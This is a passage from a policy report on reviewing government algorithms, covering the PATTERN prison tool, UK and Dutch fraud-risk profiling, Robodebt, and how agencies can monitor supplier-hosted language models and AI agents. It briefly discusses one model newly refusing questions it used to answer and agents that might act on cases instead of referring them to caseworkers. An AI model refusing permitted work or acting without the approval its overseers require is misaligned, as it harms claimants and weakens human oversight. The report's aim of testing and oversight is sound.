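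To judge competence, the inspector would have to read the reports and ask what the reviewers had tested. This matters more under OMB's current rule, which requires agencies to document their use of data on protected groups but, EconoTimes notes, no longer explicitly requires them to assess whether performance differs between demographic groups. A reviewer could fill in every field for the fraud model without checking whether it flags people born abroad more often than everyone else.

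## Have scheduled reviews found new harms, or did others find them first?

An agency can complete every required review and still learn about its worst problem from a newspaper. The fairest test of whether scheduled reviews find new harms would be a system that reviewers had to check against real outcomes every year, with the government required to publish even embarrassing results. The US federal prison system comes closest to meeting those conditions.

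### The yearly reviews of PATTERN

The First Step Act, a US law of December 2018, lets many federal prisoners earn credits towards leaving prison early. How fast they earn them depends partly on PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which predicts whether someone will be arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years of release. The developers used machine learning to set its weights, but a clerk can add up the points by hand. PATTERN uses 15 facts, such as age, criminal history and courses completed, to sort people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk, a difference of about two months a year.

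The Act requires the attorney general to review and validate the system every year and publish the result. The review must also check whether people with the same classification reoffend at different rates depending on their demographic group. None of the general AI rules compared earlier combines a yearly deadline, a statistical test and publication.

Prisons began using the PATTERN risk assessment tool in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two researchers who hadn't built the tool, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque. They read the developers' data and code, and by the autumn they had found four mistakes in the published scoring, according to the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). One mistake doubled the points women received for criminal history on the scale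 for violent reoffending, raising the maximum from 10 to 20.

Hester and Labrecque also found errors in how the developers had prepared the data. The developers had counted people who merely took part in a course as having completed it, and counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate programme. When the reviewers corrected the data and re-estimated the model, 37 of its 60 weights changed.

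They then applied the old and new weights to the 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020. About 11% (14,170 people) moved to a different risk level. Of these, 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium risk, which is the line that matters most for credits. Slightly more than half of that group (2,893) moved down, which means PATTERN had been rating them too high.

The department took longer to fix the errors than the reviewers took to find them. In the first published text, it promised to reassess all 14,170 people. In a revised text, it promised to reassess only the 1,745 whose level had changed because of the scoring mistakes, since the attorney general hadn't approved the new weights. The others kept scores based on the old weights until version 1.3 came into use in May 2022, about a year and a half after the reviewers found the problem.

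The National Institute of Justice thought the errors hadn't affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had stopped most of the programmes. But the prison bureau had also used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to decide whom to send home during the pandemic. A wrong score could have counted against someone when staying in prison was unusually dangerous.

The first review also postponed the statistical validation that the law required, because there was little point in validating a tool with known errors. That seems reasonable, but it meant that nobody tested PATTERN's fairness in its first year.

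### Staff errors and racial gaps

The second review produced two larger findings. The first came from the prison bureau's own researchers, who wrote a program that calculated risk levels from the bureau's records and compared them with the levels staff had worked out by hand. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the levels didn't match for more than 20% of people. That is over 26,000 people, nearly twice as many as the faulty weights had affected. Staff had recorded only the final level, not the points for each item, so the researchers had to pull paper files to find out what had gone wrong. Mismatches were most common in complicated items such as disciplinary reports.

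The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. The case shows that more human involvement doesn't always make a system safer, since people were the main source of error here. They were copying facts from one record to another, which requires no judgement and which software does better.

The other finding concerned race. Before launch, the developers had checked how well PATTERN ranked people within each racial group. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't. It was between 0.75 and 0.80 for every group, but a tool can rank people equally well within two groups and still score everyone in one of them too high.

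Hester and Labrecque therefore tested whether people with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. In 28 of 48 tests, the difference was statistically significant. For example, Black women were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, so PATTERN had overstated their risk relative to white women's.

For Black men, the gap was new. Hester and Labrecque found no significant difference among men released in the financial years 2014 and 2015, but a gap of 2 points among those released in 2016 and 3 points among those released in 2017. Periodic reviews are supposed to find risks like this one, which was absent from the earlier data and then grew.

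The attorney general changed the cut-offs between risk levels in April 2022, which reduced the racial differences in who was placed in the higher levels. But moving a cut-off doesn't change anyone's score, so it couldn't close the gap between people with the same score.

The third review, in March 2023, covered people released in 2018. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, it added results after one and two years and measured how much of the change in people's scores came from aging. The racial gaps remained.

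By the fourth review, the gaps had mostly widened for Black prisoners. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covered 40,293 people released in the 2019 financial year. Black men were now 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. The gap for Black women rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points in a year, while the gap for Hispanic men shrank from about 6 to just over 4.

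PATTERN still ranked people well overall, with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. But among men who didn't reoffend, it had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. The National Institute of Justice cautions that such gaps can reflect differences between the groups as well as bias in the tool. It considers comparing people with equal scores the better test, and calls the disparity found that way its "leading concern".

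The scores are hard to correct because the errors differ by scale and by group. The general scale underestimates the risk for Native American men by about 12.5 points. The violence scale underestimates it for Black men by about 5, so taking points off every Black man's score would make the general scale fairer but the violence scale less fair. The government hopes to predict new convictions instead of new arrests, which might remove part of the gap. In 2023 the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the records. In January 2026 it was still too soon to tell whether this would work, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*.

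### What the yearly cycle missed

The fourth review came out in August 2024 but covered people who had left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. A racial gap that opened in early 2019 would therefore have taken more than five years to be reported, including three years of waiting to see who reoffended.

The reviewers repeated their racial comparison using reoffending after one and two years, and the results were much the same. If they had used one-year results for people released more recently as an early warning, they might have published the same finding two years sooner.

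The reviews also never tested PATTERN on people whom prisons had scored before release. Everyone they studied had left prison before January 2020, so the reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from old records. That shows how well the scores predict reoffending, but not what happens when a prison uses them to decide who leaves early. The fifth review was going to include the first people scored before release.

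No fifth review of PATTERN had appeared by January 2026. The list of reviews on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page ended in 2024, and GAO also gave August 2024 as the date of the latest one. GAO nevertheless concluded that the Justice Department had validated PATTERN annually as required. That was generous, because the four reports came 11, 15 and 17 months apart, and another 17 months had passed since the fourth.

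The law still requires the yearly validation, but a separate requirement to send Congress an annual report on the Act expired in 2025. Congress has therefore lost one regular occasion to ask whether the validation has been done.

Other parts of the system received less attention. The law also covers the questionnaires that assess what help prisoners need, but the department didn't publish a validation of them until September 2024. It found that some of them didn't measure the needs they were supposed to. GAO, an outside auditor, found that prisons had finished only about 75% of first risk assessments within the bureau's 28-day limit. A late assessment can delay the higher rate of credit. The yearly reviews couldn't have found the late assessments, because they tested the points, not whether prisons finished on time.

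Outsiders had also raised the subject of race first. After public comments in 2019, the department removed two items that people believed would widen racial disparities: age at first arrest and whether someone had surrendered voluntarily. The reviewers measured the disparities that remained and showed that some were growing. Outsiders could not easily have done this because it required the records of tens of thousands of prisoners and the code behind their scores.

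### Britain's model for benefit advances

The PATTERN reviews were public from the start. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities by reviewing its own system, but outsiders had to force it to release the results.

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first payment. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, began using it in 2021–22, and sends flagged requests to a caseworker for review.

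The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, had recommended that DWP report every year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and people with legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability. DWP's annual report mentioned a fairness analysis of the advances model, but said only that the results didn't present "any immediate concerns". The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP hadn't published the results.

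The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* explains that DWP had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The annual report gave little indication of these disparities.

With hundreds of thousands of requests, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant, and some groups may really have higher rates of fraud. DWP was entitled to argue that the disparities were small or justified, but nobody outside the department could check that argument while the figures stayed private.

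DWP relied on its caseworkers as the safeguard, since the model never refuses an advance. A careful caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal but can't undo the wait, as with the fraud agency's false flags. If the model flags honest people in one group twice as often as those in another, they still wait twice as often for an advance, which they request because they have no money.

Pressure from Parliament led to some change. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP then committed to publishing its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In July 2025, DWP published a fairness assessment of the advances model.

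DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) calls the statistical work "experimental" and says DWP will refine it in future years. It also weighs the disparities against the scale of fraud, the safeguards, and how quickly flagged claimants are paid. Including the delay is an improvement because it counts being flagged as a harm even when the caseworker decides correctly. But DWP is judging its own model, and it decides how much disparity the savings can justify.

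The privacy group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that internal documents showed consistent, statistically significant bias in the advances model, and that DWP had also found disparities in several pilot tools. It adds that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has since looked at the question of nationality. It visited DWP and saw classified information about the model. IMA (2026) reported in August that it was assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model, and that DWP had taken steps to identify and reduce inequalities.

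This evidence is useful, but it mostly answers a narrower question than the one the fairness analysis raised. A model can flag one nationality more often without receiving anyone's nationality if it uses facts that differ between nationalities, as the next case shows.

### Eleven years of student checks in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from home receive a larger grant than those who live with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the student finance agency, used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate for claiming the larger grant while living at home. DUO considered where students and their parents lived and whether the students were on vocational courses, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The profile didn't include ethnicity, but these criteria led DUO to flag students with a non-Western migration background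 far more often than others.

Journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative group Investico, the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *Trouw* uncovered this in 2023. They had no access to the model, but they looked at students who had taken DUO to court and found that about 98% had a migration background. According to the journalists' account in Ad Valvas, an Amsterdam university magazine, they asked DUO how it knew that its checks weren't discriminatory. DUO reacted with "bemusement", because inspectors never selected anyone by surname or ethnicity.

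DUO had received warnings. A student who believed inspectors had picked him because of his Turkish background wrote to the agency, got no answer, and made a formal complaint in 2021. DUO did nothing about it until NOS got in touch two years later, when it rang him to apologise, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). DUO admitted it hadn't paid enough attention to earlier signals. Students were also winning about one in four of the court cases, which should have led somebody to question the evidence.

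The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the profile and had DUO check a random sample of students instead. The consultancy PwC later confirmed that the system had discriminated indirectly. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that Dijkgraaf found it "worrying" that nobody had evaluated the checks for so long.

The profile caused only part of the discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports official statistics showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk scores were low. The discrimination increased at each later stage of the process. Reviewers would have missed this if they had examined only the scores or assumed that the people acting on them were correcting the profile's bias.

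The government first agreed to repay all the fines and reclaimed grants, then announced a compensation scheme in 2026. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that around 10,000 students who paid fines or lost part of their grant can receive €2,000 each. Another 12,000, whom inspectors visited but who lost no money, can receive €500 each. The scheme will cost €80 million, half of it for administration, and some claims may take until 2030.

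A yearly comparison of home visits by migration background, using the national statistics office's figures, could have found the pattern in 2013.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme is relevant here because the government removed a human check and then ignored people who said the results were wrong. The scheme wasn't AI in a strict sense, since its central step was simple division.

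Before 2015, welfare officials who found a mismatch between someone's tax record and the income they had reported usually investigated it, and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the computer divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then had no income and claimed benefits until the tax year ended in June. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so she seemed to owe money.

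The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income like this might not be lawful. The scheme began the following year anyway. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and kept averaging other people's incomes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year, but concentrated on fairness and communication and didn't settle whether the debts were lawful.

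The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019 and conceded a Federal Court case days later. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

Lawyers inside government were the first to see the problem with Robodebt. A tribunal confirmed it, and an outside watchdog looked at the scheme without stopping it. No one had a duty to collect these warnings and halt the scheme. A yearly review might have done so, but only if its reviewers had asked for the legal advice and the tribunal decisions. In the later Australian case of unlawfully cancelled jobseeker payments, outside lawyers raised the problem before either agency's own checks did.

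Officials who request payslips obtain facts that the computer doesn't have, unlike prison staff who add up PATTERN points. Automation corrected errors in the prisons and created them in Robodebt, so a reviewer needs to know what a human step contributes before calling it a safeguard or a waste of time.

### Old models that nobody complained about

A 1993 federal law requires US states to profile new unemployment claimants. Most states use a statistical model to predict who is likely to run out of benefits before finding work, then refer those people to job-search help. In 2007 GAO reported that many states hadn't regularly updated or revised their models.

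An outdated model sends help to people who would have found jobs anyway and passes over others who need it. Neither group gets an alarming letter, and a claimant who never hears about a job-search workshop has nothing to appeal and no reason to contact a journalist. GAO found the problem by examining how the states maintained their models.

The best argument for scheduled reviews is probably that they could catch a system's failure to offer people help. Few people will complain about missing help they didn't know existed, whereas some of those a system wrongly accuses will eventually complain.

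### Who found what

| Problem | When it began | How long it lasted | Was a review due? | Who found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN: scoring errors and faulty weights | January 2020 | Found within a year; new weights in May 2022 | Yes, yearly | Scheduled review | 1,745 people reassessed, then a rebuilt tool |
| PATTERN: mistakes in hand scoring | Present by November 2020 | Until August 2021 | Yes, yearly | The prison bureau's own researchers | Automated scoring |
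| PATTERN: racial gaps | Some before launch, others growing since | Still present in August 2024 | Yes, yearly | Scheduled review, after general warnings from the public | New cut-offs, but the gaps remain |
| UK benefit advances: disparities in who is flagged | Unclear; model in use since 2021–22 | No public evidence that they have ended | Yes, Parliament's committee asked for yearly reports | Internal review; a charity made the results public | Published assessment |
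| DUO: discriminatory checks | 2012, after flawed pilots from 2009 | 11 years | No yearly duty, and no evaluation for a long time | Journalists | Random checks, repayments and compensation |
| Robodebt: unlawful debts | 2015 | More than 4 years | No yearly duty | Government lawyers, then a tribunal and a court | Averaging stopped, with refunds |
| US unemployment profiling: outdated models | After the 1990s, varying by state | Often years | Left largely to the states | Auditor | Recommendations to improve upkeep |

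Where reviewers had to look at outcomes regularly, they found problems, and in the prisons they found some within a year. DUO and Robodebt had no such requirement and ran much longer. This is encouraging for scheduled reviews, but there are only a handful of cases, and the systems differ in many other ways. PATTERN, for example, was new and controversial, had the support of a research agency, and came with a law that required reviewers to look for racial disparities.

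The people who found these harms also had different materials. Hester and Labrecque could read code, so they found a doubled weight that no prisoner was likely to spot. The Dutch journalists had court records, which revealed a very lopsided pattern but not which part of the profile caused it. Judges and tribunal members saw one debt at a time but could still say that the method behind it was unlawful. To catch all these problems early, an agency needs people to read the code, compare groups, and read the complaints and judgments.

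Finding a problem was often easier than acting on it. Three successive reviews of PATTERN reported racial gaps, and the gaps for Black prisoners were wider in the third. DWP found disparities and judged them tolerable. The Australian government had legal doubts about Robodebt on file before the scheme began.

### Why scandals can't give a detection rate

Most well-known cases of harmful government algorithms involve a journalist, a court or a campaign group. This is weak evidence that reviews rarely work, because when a review finds a fault and the agency quietly fixes it, there is usually no scandal and often no public record.

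Suppose 100 new harms appear in government systems in a year. Scheduled reviews find 60, and the agencies fix all 60 but announce only two. Outsiders expose 10 of the other 40. The public hears of 12 harms, 10 of which outsiders found.

Now suppose that the reviews find only six of the 100 harms. The agencies again announce two, and outsiders expose 10 of the remaining 94. The public still hears of 12 harms, 10 of which outsiders found, so newspaper readers couldn't tell whether the reviews caught 60% of harms or 6%.

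The UK advances model is a real example of this problem. If the charity hadn't asked for DWP's analysis, the public record would have contained only one sentence, saying there were no immediate concerns. Other departments may have similar documents that nobody has requested. These may describe problems that officials dealt with properly or problems they decided to accept.

Journalists are more likely to investigate a system that sends inspectors to students' homes than one that gives bad advice about workshops, so scandals are also a poor guide to which harms are common.

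PATTERN largely avoids this problem because the law requires the department to publish every review, including dull or embarrassing ones. Its record is therefore better evidence than an equal number of scandals would be. But the record can't show how many faults the reviewers missed, apart from those that someone else, such as GAO, found later. Faults that affect small groups are especially easy to miss. The fourth review included only 96 Asian women, one of whom was arrested again for a violent offence, and the National Institute of Justice warned readers to interpret such results cautiously.

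To estimate how much reviews miss, a government could have independent auditors check a random selection of recently reviewed systems. Suppose the auditors find 15 faults that must have existed at the time of the agencies' own reviews, and the agencies had recorded six of them. The reviews would then have caught roughly 40% of the faults that the auditors could find, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 64%.

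The estimate would probably be too high, because faults that are easy for the auditors to find were probably easy for the agency to find too, and both may miss the hard ones. The auditors would also have to finish their own work before reading the agency's review, or they might find the same six faults again.

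## How can agencies review language models that suppliers keep changing?

The researchers who reviewed PATTERN could read its code, and only the government changed the tool. But when an agency uses a *language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the model usually runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier can then change the model, and the agency can't see its *weights* (the numbers that determine its answers) or its training data.

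Government use of these models is growing quickly. GAO counted 32 uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, at 11 US agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. About 61% of the 2024 uses supported internal work, such as drafting and searching documents, and 15% were in services to the public.

### What can change

Suppose the fraud agency gives its caseworkers a language model. For each flagged claim, the model reads the bank statements and letters and drafts a note on whether they explain the flag. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version or withdraw it. The agency's staff may rewrite the instructions sent with every request, update the guidance the model uses, or connect it to tax records. Any of these changes can affect the notes, but the agency's changes don't come with a new version number, and the supplier's updates sometimes don't either.

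An agency might use the same model to summarise meetings for the press office and to answer claimants' questions on its website. If an update causes the model to make slightly more mistakes, that would be a nuisance for the press office but could cost a claimant a month's rent. The agency therefore has to review each use separately, with the instructions, documents and tools the model is given for that use.

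Agencies sometimes acquire AI they didn't ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an in-depth review of 13 AI purchases, describes how the General Services Administration (GSA) bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot that the vendor had offered as an extra. GSA had therefore never written requirements for the chatbot.

### How differently two versions can behave

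Some of the best evidence comes from models that judge written documents, a task similar to what a benefit agency might give them. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models the same instructions for reviewing papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, accepted 82% of a sample, while Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 12%. Of the 22 papers compared across the two versions, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Running each version again changed its verdict on only one paper, so chance can't explain the gap.

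The two versions still ranked another 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. An agency that approved every case above a fixed score could therefore see approvals fall sharply as soon as the model changed, even though the new version ranked cases in much the same order.

Newer versions aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three model replacements on research proposals, and one clearly made the scores more lenient. Another, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, made the scores nearly useless. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-scoring 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading them one at a time might not have noticed the problem. Its scores didn't cluster this way when it reviewed computer code, so agencies have good reason to test a model on the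 task it will actually do.

An update can also raise a model's average accuracy while making it fail at tasks it used to handle. Sheng and Lu (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026) studied five updates that each raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed between 17 and 40 problems that the old one had solved. These were small models from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

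A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones about tenfold, and by October the balance had reversed. The August results came from an earlier project, so differences in method may have contributed to the change, but results for the older ChatGPT-4o were roughly the same both times.

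Fixing the model version doesn't completely prevent changes in behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behavior changed even though its supplier documents the model as a fixed snapshot. The model began to refuse two questions it had previously answered. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and later it did so in every run. The weights may have stayed the same while something in the surrounding service changed.

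### Testing a model from the outside

OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before launch, even when they lack access to the code, model or data. In that case, they can send the service questions and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results. The same methods work after launch, when agencies must monitor the system for changes.

The fraud agency would start by keeping the model on one version, if its contract allows, and recording everything else that affects the answers: the instructions, documents, connected tools and settings, especially whether reasoning is switched on. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its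 behaviour worsened steadily as that share rose. An agency that switches off reasoning to save money should therefore repeat its safety tests.

Next, the agency needs a private set of test cases from its own work. Experienced officials could choose 1,000 closed claims, agree on the right answer to each, and remove identifying details. They should include plenty of unusual claims, since a random sample would contain few. The set has to stay private because a supplier that trained its model on these cases could raise the score without making the model better at new claims.

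An agency cannot keep its test questions completely secret when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier receives every question. The agency can still withhold the correct answers, replace some questions each year, and prohibit the supplier from training on the test questions.

Before testing a new version, the agency should run the current one twice. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and Kaplan uses this comparison to measure how much of the apparent change is noise. If 15 of the 1,000 answers differ between two runs of the same version, a difference of 20 after an update is little evidence that the update changed the model's behavior.

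The agency would then repeat the test whenever the supplier or agency staff change something, and perhaps monthly to catch changes that nobody announced. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using a permanent set of cases together with a fresh one. The agency can compare versions on the permanent set and include new kinds of claims in the fresh one. Officials also have to update the expected answers to the permanent cases when the law changes, or the test will count answers based on a repealed rule as correct.

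### A better average and a worse result

Suppose the supplier offers a new version, and the agency runs both versions on its 1,000 cases. Each version has to decide whether the documents explain the flag.

| Type of claim | Test cases | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 700 | 595 (85%) | 644 (92%) |
| Self-employed | 200 | 160 (80%) | 172 (86%) |
| Redundancy pay | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
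| All claims | 1,000 | 845 (84.5%) | 886 (88.6%) |

The new version makes 41 fewer mistakes overall on the test, but it makes 30 mistakes on redundancy claims, up from 10. If a car plant closes and redundancy claims rise from 10% of the total to 40%, the new version will be right about 82% of the time, compared with about 86% for the old one.

To find out why, reviewers can read just the cases where the answer changed instead of rereading all 1,000. If the new version corrects 81 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, they have 121 changed answers to read. They might discover that the new version treats any deposit above £10,000 as undeclared income. If the test had included only 10 redundancy claims, the number correct would have fallen from nine to seven, which could easily be chance.

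The agency should make the same comparison for groups of people. It can also submit a file twice, changing only the claimant's country of birth, and check whether the answers differ more often than when the file is unchanged. This test for direct discrimination takes little work, but it won't detect a model that treats people unfairly because of something associated with their origin, as DUO's risk profile did.

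If the results are acceptable, the agency can run the new version in the background for a few weeks while caseworkers still see the old version's notes. It could then use the new version for a random 10% of flagged claims, and for more if officials find no unexpected problems. In this example, it might keep the old version for redundancy claims, which is simple because it knows which claims those are. Sheng and Lu tested a more automatic approach that sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. They found a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss.

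An agency can go back to an old version of a model only if it still has access to that version, along with its instructions and documents. During a study of AI essay graders, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a provider cut off access to one of the 12 models. The agency therefore needs another fallback, such as a second model it has already tested, or enough caseworkers to read the files without a note.

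### What the contract has to say

Most of these steps depend on the supplier's cooperation. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets out terms for federal contracts, some much firmer than others:

| Contract term | How firmly OMB asks for it |
|---|---|
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system, for example quarterly or twice a year | Required |
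| The supplier gives the agency access and time for independent tests, or runs tests under close supervision | Required |
| The supplier can't train commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | Required |
| A new version must meet performance standards before release, or the supplier restores the old one | Encouraged |
| The supplier gives notice before adding new AI features | Agencies "should consider" it |

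The two weakest terms are the ones an agency most needs when a supplier changes its model. The right to test every quarter is much less useful if the supplier can replace the model the day after a test and has no duty to restore the old one. M-25-22 also applies only to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then. OMB advises agencies to keep independent test data away from the vendor, which is hard to reconcile with M-25-21's suggestion of giving the vendor evaluation data.

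Agencies have had trouble getting even basic contract terms. GAO reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a model that helped communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. As a result, FEMA couldn't require the vendor to test the model after the award. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after purchase.

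The US General Services Administration (GSA) gives agencies access to several suppliers' models through its USAi service and repeatedly runs the same tests on them. Officials said this was critical for deciding whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. Shared testing saves each agency from repeating the same work, but it can't show how well a model handles an agency's particular tasks, such as processing redundancy claims.

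None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined systematically recorded what it had learned. FEMA staff noticed that another model, which assessed disaster damage from aerial images, did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract might have had to rediscover it.

### Notice under the cloud-security rules

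Federal agencies also get notice of some changes through FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could adopt a notification process instead of having to ask permission to improve their services. The detailed rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), divide most significant changes into three types.

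FedRAMP requires no formal notice for routine changes, such as ordinary patches. For "adaptive" changes, such as adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services, the provider must notify customers within 10 business days after finishing. For "transformative" changes, such as a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, the provider must give notice 30 business days and again 10 business days before starting.

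This makes sense for security, because a new model on the same protected computers may create little new risk of a data leak. It works poorly for a benefit agency, which could use notes from a changed model for two weeks before the notice arrives. FedRAMP's examples also don't make clear how a provider should classify replacing one model version with another. The rules have been optional since July 2026 and become mandatory for providers in 2027, with some transition periods. An agency that wants to test a new version before its caseworkers use it needs to require this in its own contract.

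### Agents and the shortage of staff

Reviewing a model is harder when it acts as an *agent*, carrying out a series of actions instead of giving one answer. An agent at the fraud agency might request bank records, compare them with declared income, write to the claimant and stop the payment. If it takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only about 82% of cases without a mistake, assuming errors are independent. A mistake in one step can also affect every later step.

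Some officials think people can no longer approve each step an AI agent takes. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a disagreement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, but he would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had strong risk management, well-understood networks and continuous monitoring.

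Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences.

Rojas has a point about workload. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and an official spends two minutes approving each, that is about 333 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. Officials who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day may also stop reading them. But the agency can require approval for only some actions. If 300 of them stop a payment and an official spends 10 minutes on each, checking only those takes 50 hours.

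Continuous monitoring also needs staff, who are often harder to find. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The network monitoring that Rojas described could detect an agent opening a database it shouldn't, but not one using its proper access to stop the wrong person's payment.

Periodic review can reasonably replace some approvals of actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting letters into folders. Reviewers would check a sample of the agent's records every month and bring back approvals if errors rose. Actions that do immediate harm, such as stopping a payment, still need a check beforehand. OMB requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI even when an agency is short of staff. It also requires a fail-safe where practicable, which for this agent might be a limit of 15 stopped payments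 a day.

After an update, reviewers also need to know whether the agent has become bolder. *RADE* suggests a simple measure, with g(x) as the type of outcome for request x: the system answers, declines to answer, refers the request to a person or authorises an action. For successive versions t and t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

In practice, D is the share of test requests for which the type of outcome changes. If 40 of 500 change, D is 8%. Those 40 might include 35 that the old version referred to a caseworker and the new one would act on by itself. An official should read all 35 before release. D misses any change within one type of outcome. For example, an agent might still write to the claimant but now quote the wrong deadline. The agency therefore also has to check whether the answers are correct.

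### Using AI to review AI

If an agency has too few people to read everything, another model could mark the test answers or look through an AI agent's records. The studies of AI reviewers suggest that this can help, mainly with ranking and comparison. Guo compared Opus 5.5's rankings of 99 conference papers with the average ratings of two human reviewers. The correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. An AI reviewer might therefore help choose which 50 of an agent's 5,000 case records a person should read first.

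AI reviewers are much less reliable at deciding how many cases are good enough. Sunkavalli had 12 models grade the same student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models matched human graders' rankings of the essays about equally well, but the scores from the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points. All five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. Asking the same model several times made its score more consistent but no more accurate.

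Human marking can correct much of this. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 essays with human grades were enough to remove most of the correctable error. In the worst case, adjusting a model's scores to match the human ones cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new AI reviewer with about 200 calls before relying on it. The agency would use the results to decide whether to adjust the reviewer's scores, score everything again or not use the reviewer.

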